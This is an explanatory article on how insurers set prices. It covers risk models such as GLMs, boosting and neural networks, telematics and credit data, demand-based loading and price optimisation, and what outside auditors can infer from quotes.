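# Algorithmic pricing in insurance: risk factors, lawful price differences, and what outsiders can learn from quotes

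## What an insurance price consists of and who can see it

An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses, such as a car crash or a burst pipe, if they happen during a set period, usually a year. The customer pays the price, or premium, in advance. In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, Werner and Modlin (2016) contrast an insurer with a soup maker, who knows what a can of soup cost before selling it. An insurer has to set the price before it knows what the policy will cost.

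Insurers base prices on estimates of future claims. They look for characteristics associated with higher or lower claims, fit statistical or machine-learning models to the records of past policies, and use those models to compute a price for each applicant. Many also use a separate model to predict how the applicant will react to the price. Motor and home insurance in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now work largely this way. The applicant sees only the final price, and anyone outside the insurer who wants to learn about the models has to start from such prices.

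### From expected claims to a quote

The *pure premium* is the claims cost an insurer expects from one policy over its term, before expenses and profit. For example, if a driver has a one-in-ten chance of an accident costing 4,000 over the coming year and a nine-in-ten chance of costing nothing, the pure premium for a one-year policy is 400, the average over many such drivers.

The insurer then adds 60 for expenses, such as commission, advertising, office costs and the work of settling claims. It adds another 40 for profit, which rewards investors for the capital that stands behind the promise in a bad year. Together these make up the *loading*: what the insurer adds to the pure premium for expenses, capital and profit. The price it offers the customer is the *quoted price*:

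400 (pure premium) + 60 (expenses) + 40 (profit) = 500 (quoted price)

The loading can differ between customers, and the profit part of it can be negative when an insurer sells at a loss to win a customer it hopes to keep. Customers may also pay tax on top, such as Britain's insurance premium tax, which regulators leave out when they break a price down.

Goffard, Piette and Peters (2025) express the same split in symbols in *Market-based insurance ratemaking*. Let *X* be the customer's total losses in the year and *g(X)* the amount the policy pays after applying any deductible (the first part of the loss, which the customer bears) and any upper limit. The pure premium is the expected value *p* = E[*g(X)*], and the quoted price is *f(p)*, where *f* is the insurer's loading function. In the example, *f* could simply multiply *p* by 1.25. Two quotes are comparable only when the cover is the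 same, because a higher deductible lowers *g(X)* and with it the pure premium, even though the driver is no safer.

Someone who sees only a price of 500 cannot tell how much of it is pure premium and how much is loading. The split could be 400 and 100, or 350 and 150. More quotes help in some ways, but each new customer adds another unknown pure premium and possibly another unknown loading.

The cost estimate behind an insurance price is not always the best one the insurer has. Actuaries often call the quoted price the "commercial premium" and the insurer's best internal estimate of claims cost the "technical premium". *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) points out that the two may be based on different information. EU insurers are not allowed to let a customer's sex affect the price, but sex generally does affect their internal estimates, which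 they use to work out how much each customer is worth to them.

A *rating factor* is a characteristic of the customer, the property or the place that changes the price. In many markets, a driver's age and the age of a house are rating factors.

### Differences that follow cost and differences that follow demand

Suppose the driver's neighbour asks the same insurer for the same cover and is quoted 600, which is 100 more than the driver. The neighbour may have expected claims of 500, or may have come through a broker who takes 100 more in commission. In both cases the extra 100 is a *cost-based* price difference, because it matches a difference in what the insurer expects to spend. But the neighbour may instead cost the insurer the same as the driver and look like someone who will pay 600 without checking other insurers. The extra 100 is then profit, and the difference is *demand-based* because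 it follows willingness to pay. Insurers call the deliberate use of demand-based differences price optimisation.

The loading added to the pure premium can include costs as well as demand-based adjustments. These costs include commission and the risk margin that insurers add because their estimates are uncertain. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) notes that this margin can introduce differences of its own even when the underlying cost estimate is acceptable. A customer of a rare kind might pay more just because the insurer has little data about such customers. An unequal loading is therefore a reason to ask about demand-based pricing, but it doesn't prove that the insurer uses it.

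Economists mostly use the term "price discrimination" for demand-based price differences. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the economic theory, rejects the everyday definition (same product, different prices) because prices may differ only because some people cost more to serve. He prefers George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when it sells similar goods at different ratios of price to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The driver above costs 460 in claims and expenses and pays 500, a ratio of about 1.09. A riskier driver who costs 920 and pays 1,000 has the same ratio, so under this definition there is no price discrimination, even though the riskier driver pays twice as much.

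The ratio test gives some odd results in insurance when applied literally. If the insurer added a flat 40 of profit to both drivers' prices, the riskier driver would pay 960, a ratio of 1.04, and would count as the beneficiary of discrimination. The actuarial writer R. Guy Thomas avoids this in a 2022 comment by defining "nonrisk price discrimination" as individual price variations that do not reflect expected costs. The flat profit would not meet that definition, because the price gap of 460 equals the cost gap.

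Varian also says that a seller needs some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to stop them reselling to each other in order to price-discriminate. Insurers meet these conditions fairly easily. They have market power over customers who don't compare prices, the application form gives them much of the information they need to sort customers, and a driver cannot resell a cheap policy to a neighbour.

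In insurance, "discrimination" can be a neutral term. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) uses it for the industry's routine practice of grouping customers into classes of similar risk and treating the classes differently. Insurance law prohibits *unfair* discrimination, which in US state law usually means a price difference that cost does not justify. Under a North Carolina statute, for example, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it equitably reflects differences in expected losses and expenses. Legal tests vary a good deal between jurisdictions, however, and cost is not always a sufficient defence. The EU bans pricing by sex even where men and women have different expected claims.

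### Why insurers separate customers at all

Competition makes it hard for an insurer to keep charging everyone the same price, which would avoid most of these arguments. Werner and Modlin describe a market of 100,000 customers, half of them high-risk with an expected cost of $230 a year and half low-risk with an expected cost of $130. Each of two insurers starts with 25,000 customers from each group, and the example assumes no expenses or profit. One insurer charges everyone the average, $180. The other finds a rating factor that distinguishes the groups and charges high-risk customers $230 and low-risk customers $130.

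If nobody switched insurers, the flat-price insurer would break even, with its low-risk customers overpaying by $50 each to cover the high-risk ones. But suppose one customer in ten shops around every year and takes the cheaper offer. Low-risk shoppers leave for the rival's $130 price, and the rival's high-risk shoppers switch to the flat-price insurer for $180. The flat-price insurer then has to raise its price to cover its riskier mix of customers, and the new price becomes too low as soon as more shoppers switch.

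| | Low-risk customers | High-risk customers | Flat price | Result for the flat-price insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25,000 | 25,000 | $180.00 | $0 |
| Year 1 | 22,500 | 27,500 | $180.00 | –$250,000 |
| Year 5 | 14,762 | 35,238 | $197.20 | –$163,775 |

This is *adverse selection*. An insurer that charges one price to customers of different risk keeps the high-risk ones and loses the low-risk ones to a competitor that prices by risk. In the example, this continues until the flat-price insurer also starts pricing by risk, runs out of money, or has only high-risk customers left at $230. The pace depends heavily on the one-in-ten assumption. If fewer customers shopped around, or if they knew little about rival prices, an insurer could keep using a crude price for a long time.

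The theoretical argument is older and does not require a rival with better data. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) assume that no insurer can tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. A single contract that both groups buy still cannot last in their model, because a competitor can offer somewhat less cover at a lower price on terms that appeal only to low-risk customers, who identify themselves by choosing it. They also found that under some conditions the market has no stable set of contracts.

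Judson Boomhower, an economist who has studied how US companies price wildfire risk, told Green (2026), in *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, that some insurers build very fine-grained prices, while others use broad categories and deal with selection through underwriting, the decision whom to accept. Fine-grained pricing costs money to build and, in the stricter states, to get approved by the regulator. Quotes may therefore not show part of how an insurer treats risk, because the insurer turns some customers away without offering them a price.

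### The chain from application form to screen

To get a quote, an applicant fills in a form with their name, address, date of birth, details of the car or house, and past claims. The insurer adds data it already holds or buys from others, such as credit agencies. *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), a market study by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that companies used from fewer than 50 to more than 400 rating factors. Some, such as having a smoke detector, had an obvious link to risk. Others that fed into the final price or the profit margin included the applicant's web browser, the time of day, and where the applicant shopped.

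These data go into a *risk model*, which predicts the pure premium from the rating factors. The insurer adds its expenses, then uses a *demand model* to predict whether the customer will buy or renew at a given price. It uses that prediction to choose its margin, often within a cap or a floor. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) describes insurers as moving from purely cost-based pricing towards pricing that also takes predicted demand into account.

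Insurers can use the same factor twice, first to estimate risk and then to set the margin. British firms did this with policyholder age, among other factors. If a quote rises when the applicant's age changes, the rise may come from the risk model, the demand model or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the quote alone.

The price can change further before the customer sees it. A broker, bank or retailer that sells the policy sometimes receives a net price from the insurer and sets the final price itself. A comparison website, which returns several insurers' quotes for one set of answers, charges the insurer a fee for each sale, and customers' premiums have to cover that fee. Insurers also test small price changes to see how many customers respond. An outsider who collects quotes during a test could mistake the resulting price differences for the effect of a rating factor.

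The British study describes the market before January 2022, when the regulator banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The ban limits one use of the demand model but doesn't change the order of the steps.

### Who can see which link

An *outside auditor* here means a researcher, journalist or consumer group without access to the insurer's records. A *supervisor* is a public authority with legal power over insurers.

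| Link in the chain | Customer | Rival insurer | Outside auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on the form | Own answers | Answers it enters for test quotes | Answers it enters for test quotes | On request |
| Purchased data | Rarely | Only what it buys itself | Rarely | On request, if the insurer knows what they contain |
| Risk model and pure premium | No | No, but it can make its own estimate | No | On request |
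| Demand model and loading | No | No | No | On request |
| Quoted price | Own quotes | Many quotes | Many quotes | Many quotes |

Where a regulator publishes the rates that insurers submit for approval, rivals and auditors can read some of the middle rows too.

Customers know the least about how their price was set. They know what they entered and what price they were quoted, but often not why they were asked a particular question. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why the same insurance risk can now produce very different prices*, reports on an Australian industry review of online motor insurance applications at 13 insurers. Some of these insurers could not show how certain questions were relevant to their decisions.

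A rival insurer can learn much more. Goffard and colleagues describe how a company can fill in competitors' web forms itself or buy the results from a data broker that does this automatically. The rival still doesn't know its competitors' loading functions. But if it is already in the market, it can use its own claims records to estimate what a given driver costs, then subtract that from a competitor's quote to get a rough idea of the loading. This estimate is less reliable when the two insurers' customers differ.

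The auditor can collect the same quotes but has no claims records to compare them with. By changing one answer and keeping the rest the same, it can establish that an insurer charges 100 more for a certain postcode. Finding out whether people in that postcode cost 100 more to insure requires claims data, however many quotes the auditor collects from that insurer.

A supervisor can ask insurers for the breakdown directly. For *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), a review of home insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority asked 18 firms to split their premiums into risk premium, expenses and margin for a range of customer types, and held more than 100 meetings with their pricing staff. Even so, firms did not supply figures for every customer type, and the margins depended on assumptions about how to divide costs between customers. The regulator also asked firms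 how they knew that the data they bought did not discriminate by race or another attribute covered by equality law. Many could not answer without first contacting the supplier, and some had done no checks of their own and relied on the supplier to obey the law.

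## Estimating expected claims cost from risk factors

A risk model is based on records of past policies. Each record lists the customer's rating factors, how long the policy ran, how many claims the customer made and how much those claims cost.

### Claim frequency and claim severity

Most risk models have two parts. *Frequency* is the number of claims per year of cover, and *severity* is the average cost of a claim. If a reference group of drivers makes 0.08 claims a year (eight for every hundred cars) at an average of 3,750 each, the pure premium is:

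0.08 × 3,750 = 300

Insurers usually model claim frequency and average claim cost separately because a factor can raise one and lower the other. City traffic, for example, may cause more collisions but at lower speeds. If city drivers claim 1.625 times as often as other drivers and their average claim costs 0.8 times as much, their pure premium is 1.3 times as high.

A frequency model also has to allow for how long each policy was in force, which actuaries call *exposure*, so that a six-month policy counts as half a year. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) uses a public dataset of French motor liability insurance, which covers harm to other people. The dataset has 676,782 policies and 35,976 claims, or 5.3 claims per hundred policies. But many of the policies cover less than a year, and they total only 357,134 years. The annual frequency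 is therefore 10.07 claims per hundred years of cover, almost twice the first figure. A severity model instead weights each average claim size by the number of claims behind it. An average over two claims has half the variance of a single claim, so it gets twice the weight.

### How a regression becomes a table of relativities

Dividing young drivers' average claims cost by older drivers' gives the wrong relativity for young drivers when age is correlated with other risk factors. Suppose that being young multiplies the expected cost by 1.8 and living in a city multiplies it by 1.3, and that 80 per cent of young drivers but only 40 per cent of older ones live in cities. Young drivers then cost 1.99 times as much as older ones on average, partly because more of them live in cities. An insurer that multiplied by 1.99 and then by a city relativity would count part of the city effect twice.

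A *generalised linear model* (GLM) avoids this by estimating all the relativities together, so each one measures its factor's effect with the others held fixed. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe GLMs as nearly universal in personal insurance pricing. Their book is a set text for the exams of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for US property and casualty actuaries.

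For claim frequency, the usual GLM is:

ln(*μ*) = ln(*E*) + *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ

Here *μ* is the expected number of claims and *E* is the exposure in years. Each *x* is a rating factor, often coded as 1 if the customer belongs to a category and 0 if not, and the *β*s are coefficients that the software estimates. The logarithm on the left is the *log link*. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

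*μ* = *E* × e^*β*₀ × e^(*β*₁*x*₁) × … × e^(*β*ₚ*x*ₚ)

Each e^*β* is a relativity. The severity model has the same form without the exposure term, and multiplying the two sets of relativities gives one table for the pure premium. For a year's cover in the running example, the table looks like this:

| | Coefficient (add) | Relativity (multiply) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.704 | 300 |
| Young driver | 0.588 | 1.8 |
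| City | 0.262 | 1.3 |
| Powerful car | 0.095 | 1.1 |
| Pure premium | 6.649 | 772.20 |

The Casualty Actuarial Society text gives practical reasons for multiplying instead of adding. Fixed-dollar discounts can push a price below zero. Charging the same $500 for a traffic violation on a $1,000 policy and a $10,000 one also makes little sense, whereas a 10 per cent surcharge works for both.

The software estimates the coefficients by finding the values that make the observed claims most probable. This requires an assumption about how claims vary around their expected value. Analysts usually assume a Poisson distribution for claim counts and a gamma distribution for claim amounts. Under the gamma assumption, the variance grows with the square of the expected amount, so a given gap between actual and expected amounts has less influence on the coefficients in groups with more expensive claims.

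The software also reports how uncertain each coefficient is. In a made-up example from the same text, SUVs have a frequency coefficient of 1.23 compared with saloon cars, which gives a relativity of 3.421. Vans have a coefficient of –0.30 and a relativity of 0.741, but their standard error is 0.436, larger in magnitude than the coefficient, so the data do not show that vans differ from saloons. Saloons are an arbitrary choice of base. Using vans instead would change every relativity for vehicle type without changing any predicted frequency. Someone who worked out relativities from an insurer's prices could therefore produce a correct table that looks quite different from the insurer's own.

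Motor claims costs are typically highest for teenage drivers, fall through the twenties and thirties, and rise again in old age. A single coefficient for age cannot capture this pattern because it makes the predicted cost either rise or fall steadily with age. Analysts therefore either divide age into bands or use a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which fits a smooth curve for each numerical factor.

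Insurers can set some relativities outside the GLM. For example, an insurer may have worked out separately that a policy with a $1,000 deductible should cost 0.95 times as much as one with a $500 deductible. It can fix that relativity in advance and use the software to fit the others while holding that one constant.

### Postcodes and car models with few claims

An age band may have thousands of drivers, but many postcodes and car models have only a few. At 0.08 claims a year, an insurer would expect four claims from a postcode with 50 years of cover. Six claims would give the postcode a raw relativity of 1.5, but the two extra claims could easily be chance.

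Actuaries deal with this through *credibility*. They average the postcode's own experience with that of a wider area, and give the postcode more weight the more data it has. If the postcode's relativity is 1.5, the wider area's is 1, and the postcode gets a weight of 0.2, the combined relativity is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. Insurers also group postcodes into territories, and group car models by value, power and repair cost. Neighbours on opposite sides of a territory boundary can then get different prices for much the same risk.

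Many insurers build a separate geographic model and feed its result into the main one. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, by Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, covers this kind of blending and factors with very many categories. The book became exam material for US actuaries in October 2026. Neural networks can handle such factors with an *embedding*, which represents each category by a short list of numbers. The software estimates these numbers with the rest of the model, and regions or car brands with similar claims tend to get similar numbers.

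### Interactions that the table lacks

An *interaction* exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko give the example of an 18-year-old with a high-powered car in a dense city, whose risk may be greater than three separate relativities imply. Suppose that young drivers of powerful cars turn out to cost 1.2 times what the table predicts. The pure premium for the city driver above should then be:

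772.20 × 1.2 = 926.64

An insurer that used the table would undercharge this driver by 154.44 a year.

A GLM can include the interaction if the analyst adds a variable that equals 1 only for young drivers of powerful cars. Its coefficient would be ln(1.2), or 0.182. Knowing which combinations to add is harder, because there are so many. Forty rating factors make 780 pairs, and some British insurers use more than 400 factors, which make more than 79,800 pairs. If the analyst leaves out the interaction between driver age and car power, the GLM spreads the extra cost over all young drivers and all powerful cars, and a young driver with a small car pays somewhat too much.

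*Gradient boosting* searches for such combinations automatically. It builds a prediction out of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts policies by yes-or-no conditions, such as "under 25" and then "over 150 horsepower", and assigns one value to each final group, or leaf. The procedure goes like this:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, the portfolio average.
2. Compare each policy's actual claims with the prediction.
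3. Fit a small tree to the differences. The algorithm tries many possible conditions and keeps those that best separate policies with too high a prediction from policies with too low a one.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's values to the predictions. With a log link, this multiplies each prediction by a number close to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until predictions stop improving on policies held back from the fitting.

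Suppose the early trees have already reproduced the three relativities. The remaining differences average about zero, except among young drivers of powerful cars. A tree that splits on age, and then splits the young drivers on power, puts young drivers of powerful cars in their own leaf. If each such tree adds a tenth of the remaining correction, the first multiplies the group's prediction by 1.018. The multiplier reaches 1.126 after ten trees and 1.199 after fifty. A tree with only one condition could not isolate this group, because it can split drivers by age or by power, but not both.

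Ordinary boosting can combine many factors in one tree, which makes the result hard to interpret. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, tested a more restricted version. It boosts one factor at a time in rotation, then finds and fits the pairs that interact most. The finished model has one curve per factor and one grid per chosen pair, all of which an analyst can inspect. In data on French accidental-damage cover, the grid for driver age and vehicle age raised the expected claim size for very young drivers in very old cars and lowered it for older drivers in older cars.

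A *neural network* computes interactions differently. It passes the rating factors through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Let "young" and "powerful" each be 1 or 0, and consider a unit that computes max(0, young + powerful – 1). Its output is 1 for a young driver with a powerful car and 0 for everyone else. If the next layer multiplies that output by 0.182 and adds it to the log of the prediction, the prediction for young drivers with powerful cars is multiplied by the missing factor of 1.2. In practice, the weights start at random values and training changes them in small steps that reduce the prediction error, so individual units rarely end up with such a clear meaning.

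A *combined actuarial neural network* keeps an existing GLM or boosted model and fits only an adjustment to its prediction. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) presents another design, a network made only of components that each handle one pair of factors.

Blier-Wong and Kusmenko wrote out each policyholder's details as a short text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and gave a reduced version of that list to an ordinary GLM. The text adds no facts about the customer, but the numbers for age can depend on the car and region mentioned alongside it, so the GLM may be able to use combinations that nobody specified.

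### How much accuracy the complex models add

Researchers compare these models on policies they held back from the fitting. The usual error measure for claim counts is the *Poisson deviance*. For a policy with *N* claims and a prediction of *μ*, it is:

2 × [*N* ln(*N*/*μ*) – (*N* – *μ*)]

The first term counts as zero when there are no claims. Researchers average the result over all policies, and a lower average is better. A driver predicted to make 0.08 claims contributes 0.16 if they make none and 3.21 if they make one. Even a perfect model would have a deviance well above zero, because who crashes in a given year is mostly chance. A tiny percentage improvement can therefore be a fair share of the improvement that is possible.

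*Tab-TRM* (2026) compares a range of models on the French liability data. The deviance, in hundredths, falls from 25.445 with no rating factors to 24.102 with a GLM and 23.589 with the best model, an average of ten neural networks of the paper's own design. The GLM achieves 72 per cent of the total reduction. A GAM reaches 23.956. An average of networks limited to pairs of factors reaches 23.667, which closes most of the gap between the GLM and the best model, so combinations of three or more factors seem to add little on these data.

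| Comparison | Data | Error measure | GLM | Best alternative shown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tab-TRM* | French motor liability | Poisson deviance | 0.24102 | 0.23589 (neural networks) | 2.1% |
| Blier-Wong and Kusmenko | French motor liability | Poisson deviance | 0.3211 | 0.3120 (GLM on language-model numbers) | 2.8% |
| Krúpová and colleagues, frequency | French accidental damage, 2012–2021 | Poisson deviance | 0.3339 | 0.3303 (boosting) | 1.1% |
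| Krúpová and colleagues, severity | French accidental damage, 2012–2021 | Gamma deviance | 0.7364 | 0.7318 (boosting with pairs) | 0.6% |

Only the reductions are comparable between rows, since the studies prepared and divided their data differently.

In Blier-Wong and Kusmenko's test, ordinary boosted trees reached a deviance of 0.3145, a reduction of 2.1 per cent. Their method looked far better when only 500 policies were available for fitting. The GLM's deviance was then 1.208, against 0.359 for the best model with language-model inputs. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the GLM had 48 variables and 500 of these policies would contain about 27 claims. An actuary with so little data would use a much smaller model.

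The gains that Krúpová and colleagues measured probably understate what boosting adds, because the researchers built their GLM's bands from the output of a boosted model. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, predicted claim frequency no more accurately than that GLM. For severity, their statistical tests did not identify one model as the most accurate.

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) compares models on motor portfolios from Australia, Belgium, France and Norway. A network built on a boosted model had the lowest error in predicting claim frequency on the first three, although in Belgium a network built on a GLM was statistically as good. On the Norwegian data, which had few rating factors, a GLM was enough. No model was consistently best for severity. Networks that didn't start from an existing model often did worse than boosting. The results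 fit those of an earlier comparison, *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019), where boosted trees beat GLMs, single trees and random forests. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, also found XGBoost more accurate than a GLM, but with larger differences between groups on their fairness measures.

A well-built GLM is hard to beat by much on the data researchers can get. But the French liability file has only nine rating factors, and an insurer with hundreds has more room for interactions between them. A one or two per cent improvement can also matter commercially, because the insurer with the cruder model is exposed to adverse selection.

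### Making a complex model fit for pricing

Boosted trees and neural networks follow the data closely, including the noise where data are thin. Suppose drivers with two past claims cost 1.35 times the base, while the few drivers with three cost 1.30 times. A model that reproduced this dip could lead to a lower price after a third claim, which an insurer would struggle to explain to a customer. An analyst can prevent this with a *monotonic constraint*, which requires that the prediction never fall as past claims rise. The boosting algorithm then rejects any split that would break the rule and limits later corrections so that they can't undo it. The constraint suits past claims or annual mileage, but not age, because expected cost falls with age and then rises.

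A model's total predicted claims may also differ from total actual claims. With a Poisson GLM with a log link, the two are equal on the data used to fit the model, both overall and within each category of each categorical factor. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that boosted trees and neural networks generally lose this balance and predict too few claims overall. An insurer that based its prices on such a model would collect too little money.

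The simplest correction is to multiply all predictions by the same number. If the model predicts total claims of 9.6 million and the records show 10 million, that number is 1.042. The total is then right, but the insurer may still charge city drivers too little and rural drivers too much. A finer correction groups customers who have the same prediction and replaces it with their average actual cost. If customers with a prediction of 300 actually cost 320 on average, their new prediction is 320. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) recommends this kind of correction for boosted models. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* does the averaging separately within chosen groups, so that predictions match claims in each group too. However, averaging can lose information by giving the same prediction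 to customers whom the original model kept apart.

Many insurers also want to turn the finished model back into tables, which staff can explain, regulators can read and older computer systems can run. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* describes one way. The analyst sets every policy in the portfolio to the same driver age, say 30, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each age. The analyst then groups ages with similar averages into bands. After doing the same for the other factors and for pairs of factors, the analyst fits a GLM using the bands.

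On the French portfolio, the resulting tables had a deviance of 0.2738, compared with 0.2761 for a GLM built in the usual way. The tables used eight factors and nine interactions, while the usual GLM used six factors and no interactions. On the Australian and Belgian portfolios, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The tables' predictions can still differ widely from the full model's for unusual customers. For a medium-risk driver in the French data, the tables predicted 0.106 claims a year and the full model 0.101. For a 72-year-old in Corsica with a bad claims record, the tables predicted 0.361 and the full model 0.519. At the same cost per claim, that driver's pure premium would be 44 per cent higher if based on the full model. An outsider can use much the same technique to imitate an insurer's model from quotes, but would be copying prices instead of claims predictions.

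### Credit scores, driving data and aerial images

Better inputs can improve a risk model as much as better mathematics. One such input is the *credit-based insurance score*, which a data company calculates from information in someone's credit report, such as late payments, debts and the length of their credit history. It resembles a lender's credit score but is weighted to predict insurance claims instead of default. Motor and home insurers use these scores in most US states, but some states ban or restrict them.

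Actuaries have long argued about whether credit-based insurance scores add anything once a model includes other factors. Wu and Guszcza asked in the title of a paper in a 2003 Casualty Actuarial Society collection whether credit score "really" explains insurance losses. In a 2007 report to Congress on car insurance, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the scores predicted both the number of claims and their total cost, even after it allowed for other rating factors, but it could not establish why. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers, or people with little money may be more likely to claim for minor damage. Insurers had supplied the data voluntarily, and one commissioner dissented, partly because of doubts about the data.

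*Driving data*, or telematics, come from a device plugged into the car, a phone app or the car's own electronics. They can include distance, time of day, speed and hard braking. Age and postcode are only indirectly related to how someone drives, so direct measurements ought to improve predictions of claims. *Unravelling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2018) studied a Belgian insurance product aimed at young drivers. Driving data improved the predictions of claim frequency and made the driver's sex redundant as a rating factor.

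Monitoring also changes how people drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, found that drivers in a large US insurer's programme became about 30 per cent safer while the insurer monitored them. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) found that customers in another US programme cut their daily hard braking by 21 per cent on average after six months. This complicates prediction, because an insurer that monitors someone for only a few months records unusually careful driving. Both studies looked at people who chose to sign up, often for a discount, and drivers who have no choice might respond differently.

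In March 2024, the *New York Times* reported that General Motors and other carmakers had shared records of customers' driving with the data brokers LexisNexis and Verisk, which supplied them to insurers. Some drivers did not know that companies were collecting their data until their premiums went up. Texas sued General Motors that August. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of collecting precise location data as often as every three seconds and selling it without drivers' informed consent. The proposed settlement barred General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

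Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in January 2025. According to the complaint, Arity paid the makers of phone apps, such as the family-tracking app Life360, to include its software, and used it to collect driving data on more than 45 million Americans. The state alleged that these people had not meaningfully consented. It also alleged that the software could mistake a passenger for the driver, so that someone who rode in a speeding taxi might get a worse driving record. Such errors would make the data a less accurate measure of how a person drives.

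Aerial images matter mostly for home insurance. Software estimates the condition of the roof or detects overhanging trees and swimming pools, and the insurer uses the results as rating factors or to decide whether to offer cover. Roof condition affects the risk of storm damage, and owners may not know or report it accurately. There is little independent evidence on how much the images improve predictions, and many of the published figures come from companies that sell them. In a related study using photographs taken from the street, Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019) recorded the age, type and condition of houses at 20,000 addresses of an insurer's customers, and found that using these details improved on the insurer's own model of car accident risk. Because a house does not cause car accidents, these details must be correlated with characteristics of the people who live there.

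All of these inputs make outside audits harder. The insurer looks them up using the applicant's name, address or car, so they can change a quote without appearing on the form. An invented test customer has no credit history or driving record to look up.

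## Setting the quoted price above expected cost

After the risk model estimates a customer's expected claims cost, the insurer chooses a loading, the amount it charges above that cost. It can apply the same multiplier to everyone, or it can vary the loading according to how it expects each customer to react to the price, a practice called price optimisation.

### Predicting who will accept a price

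Insurers fit a demand model to records of past offers, which show the customer's characteristics, the price and whether the customer bought or renewed. They add rivals' prices where they can get them, because a customer quoted 500 is more likely to buy if rivals charge 550 than if they charge 450.

The usual choice is a logistic regression, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Tamraz and Yang (2017), in *Price Optimisation for New Business*, write the probability of a sale after a price change of *δ* as:

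*π*(*δ*) = 1 / (1 + e^(–*Tδ*) / *c*)

Here *c* is the odds of a sale at the current price, and *T* is a negative number that measures the customer's sensitivity to price. Suppose two customers each have a 50 per cent chance of buying, so *c* is 1, and the insurer raises both prices by 10 per cent. The chance falls to 45 per cent for the first customer, whose *T* is –2, and to 27 per cent for the second, whose *T* is –10.

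Tamraz and Yang also try a stepped demand curve, on the theory that buyers care mainly about how a quote ranks against rival quotes. In their example, an insurer quotes 568 and its nearest rivals quote 532 and 596. Raising the price to 580 leaves the chance of a sale at 55 per cent, because the insurer keeps its place in the ranking. At 680, it has dropped behind three rivals and the chance is 40 per cent.

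### Why past sales can mislead

An insurer's records do not show directly how customers respond to price, because past prices followed risk. Suppose the true percentages of customers who leave at renewal are these:

| | Price up 2% | Price up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Recent claim | 5% leave | 15% leave |
| No recent claim | 15% leave | 25% leave |

In both groups, the larger increase drives away another ten customers in every hundred. But customers with a recent claim are less likely to leave at any price, perhaps because other insurers would charge them more too. If the insurer gave the 10 per cent increase to everyone with a claim and the 2 per cent increase to everyone else, its records would show 15 per cent leaving in each group. Price would seem to have made no difference. This is an example of *confounding*, because risk affects both the price and the customer's decision. Adding claims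 history to the regression would not help, because nobody with a claim got the small increase.

An insurer can avoid the problem with an experiment, raising or lowering some quotes at random so that the groups that get different prices have the same mix of risks. The experiment has to be large, because customers on comparison websites may accept fewer than 2 per cent of even a successful insurer's quotes, according to *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* (Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). If a small price rise would cut sales from 2 per cent of quotes to 1.8 per cent, the usual rule for sample sizes gives roughly 75,000 quotes at each price to detect the change reliably. The insurer would need many more to learn whether young and old customers react differently.

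Insurers can also try to correct for confounding in ordinary records. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* does this with 71,522 renewal offers that a large Dutch motor insurer made between 2017 and 2019. Customers left after 29 per cent of them. The data also include the prices of six large competitors. One version of the method goes like this:

1. Sort the price changes into five bands. The lowest runs from a cut of 9.28 per cent to a rise of 1.53 per cent, and the highest ends at a rise of 27.01 per cent.
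2. Use each customer's risk characteristics to estimate the probability that the insurer would put them in each band. This probability is the *propensity score*.
3. For each band a customer was not in, find the ten customers in that band with the closest propensity scores. Draw from their decisions at random to stand in for what this customer would have done.
4. Fit the demand model to the completed data.

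Customers with equal propensity scores have similar risk characteristics on average, whichever band they are in, so comparing them across bands comes close to an experiment. This requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the price change and the customer's decision. That is likely, according to the study, because the insurer calculated its price changes from recorded characteristics, but nobody can test it. Every customer must also have had some chance of being placed in each band, which is not true in the example with recent claims.

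The Dutch customers with the cheapest policies were generally the most likely to leave, probably because people who find the cheapest policy tend to keep comparing. Departures also rose sharply around very small price changes. According to the study, this is because any notice of a change prompts customers to look at other offers, so insurers often prefer to leave a price alone.

### Choosing the most profitable price

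With an expected cost *C* and a demand model *π*(*P*), the insurer can look for the price *P* that maximises:

expected profit = (*P* – *C*) × *π*(*P*)

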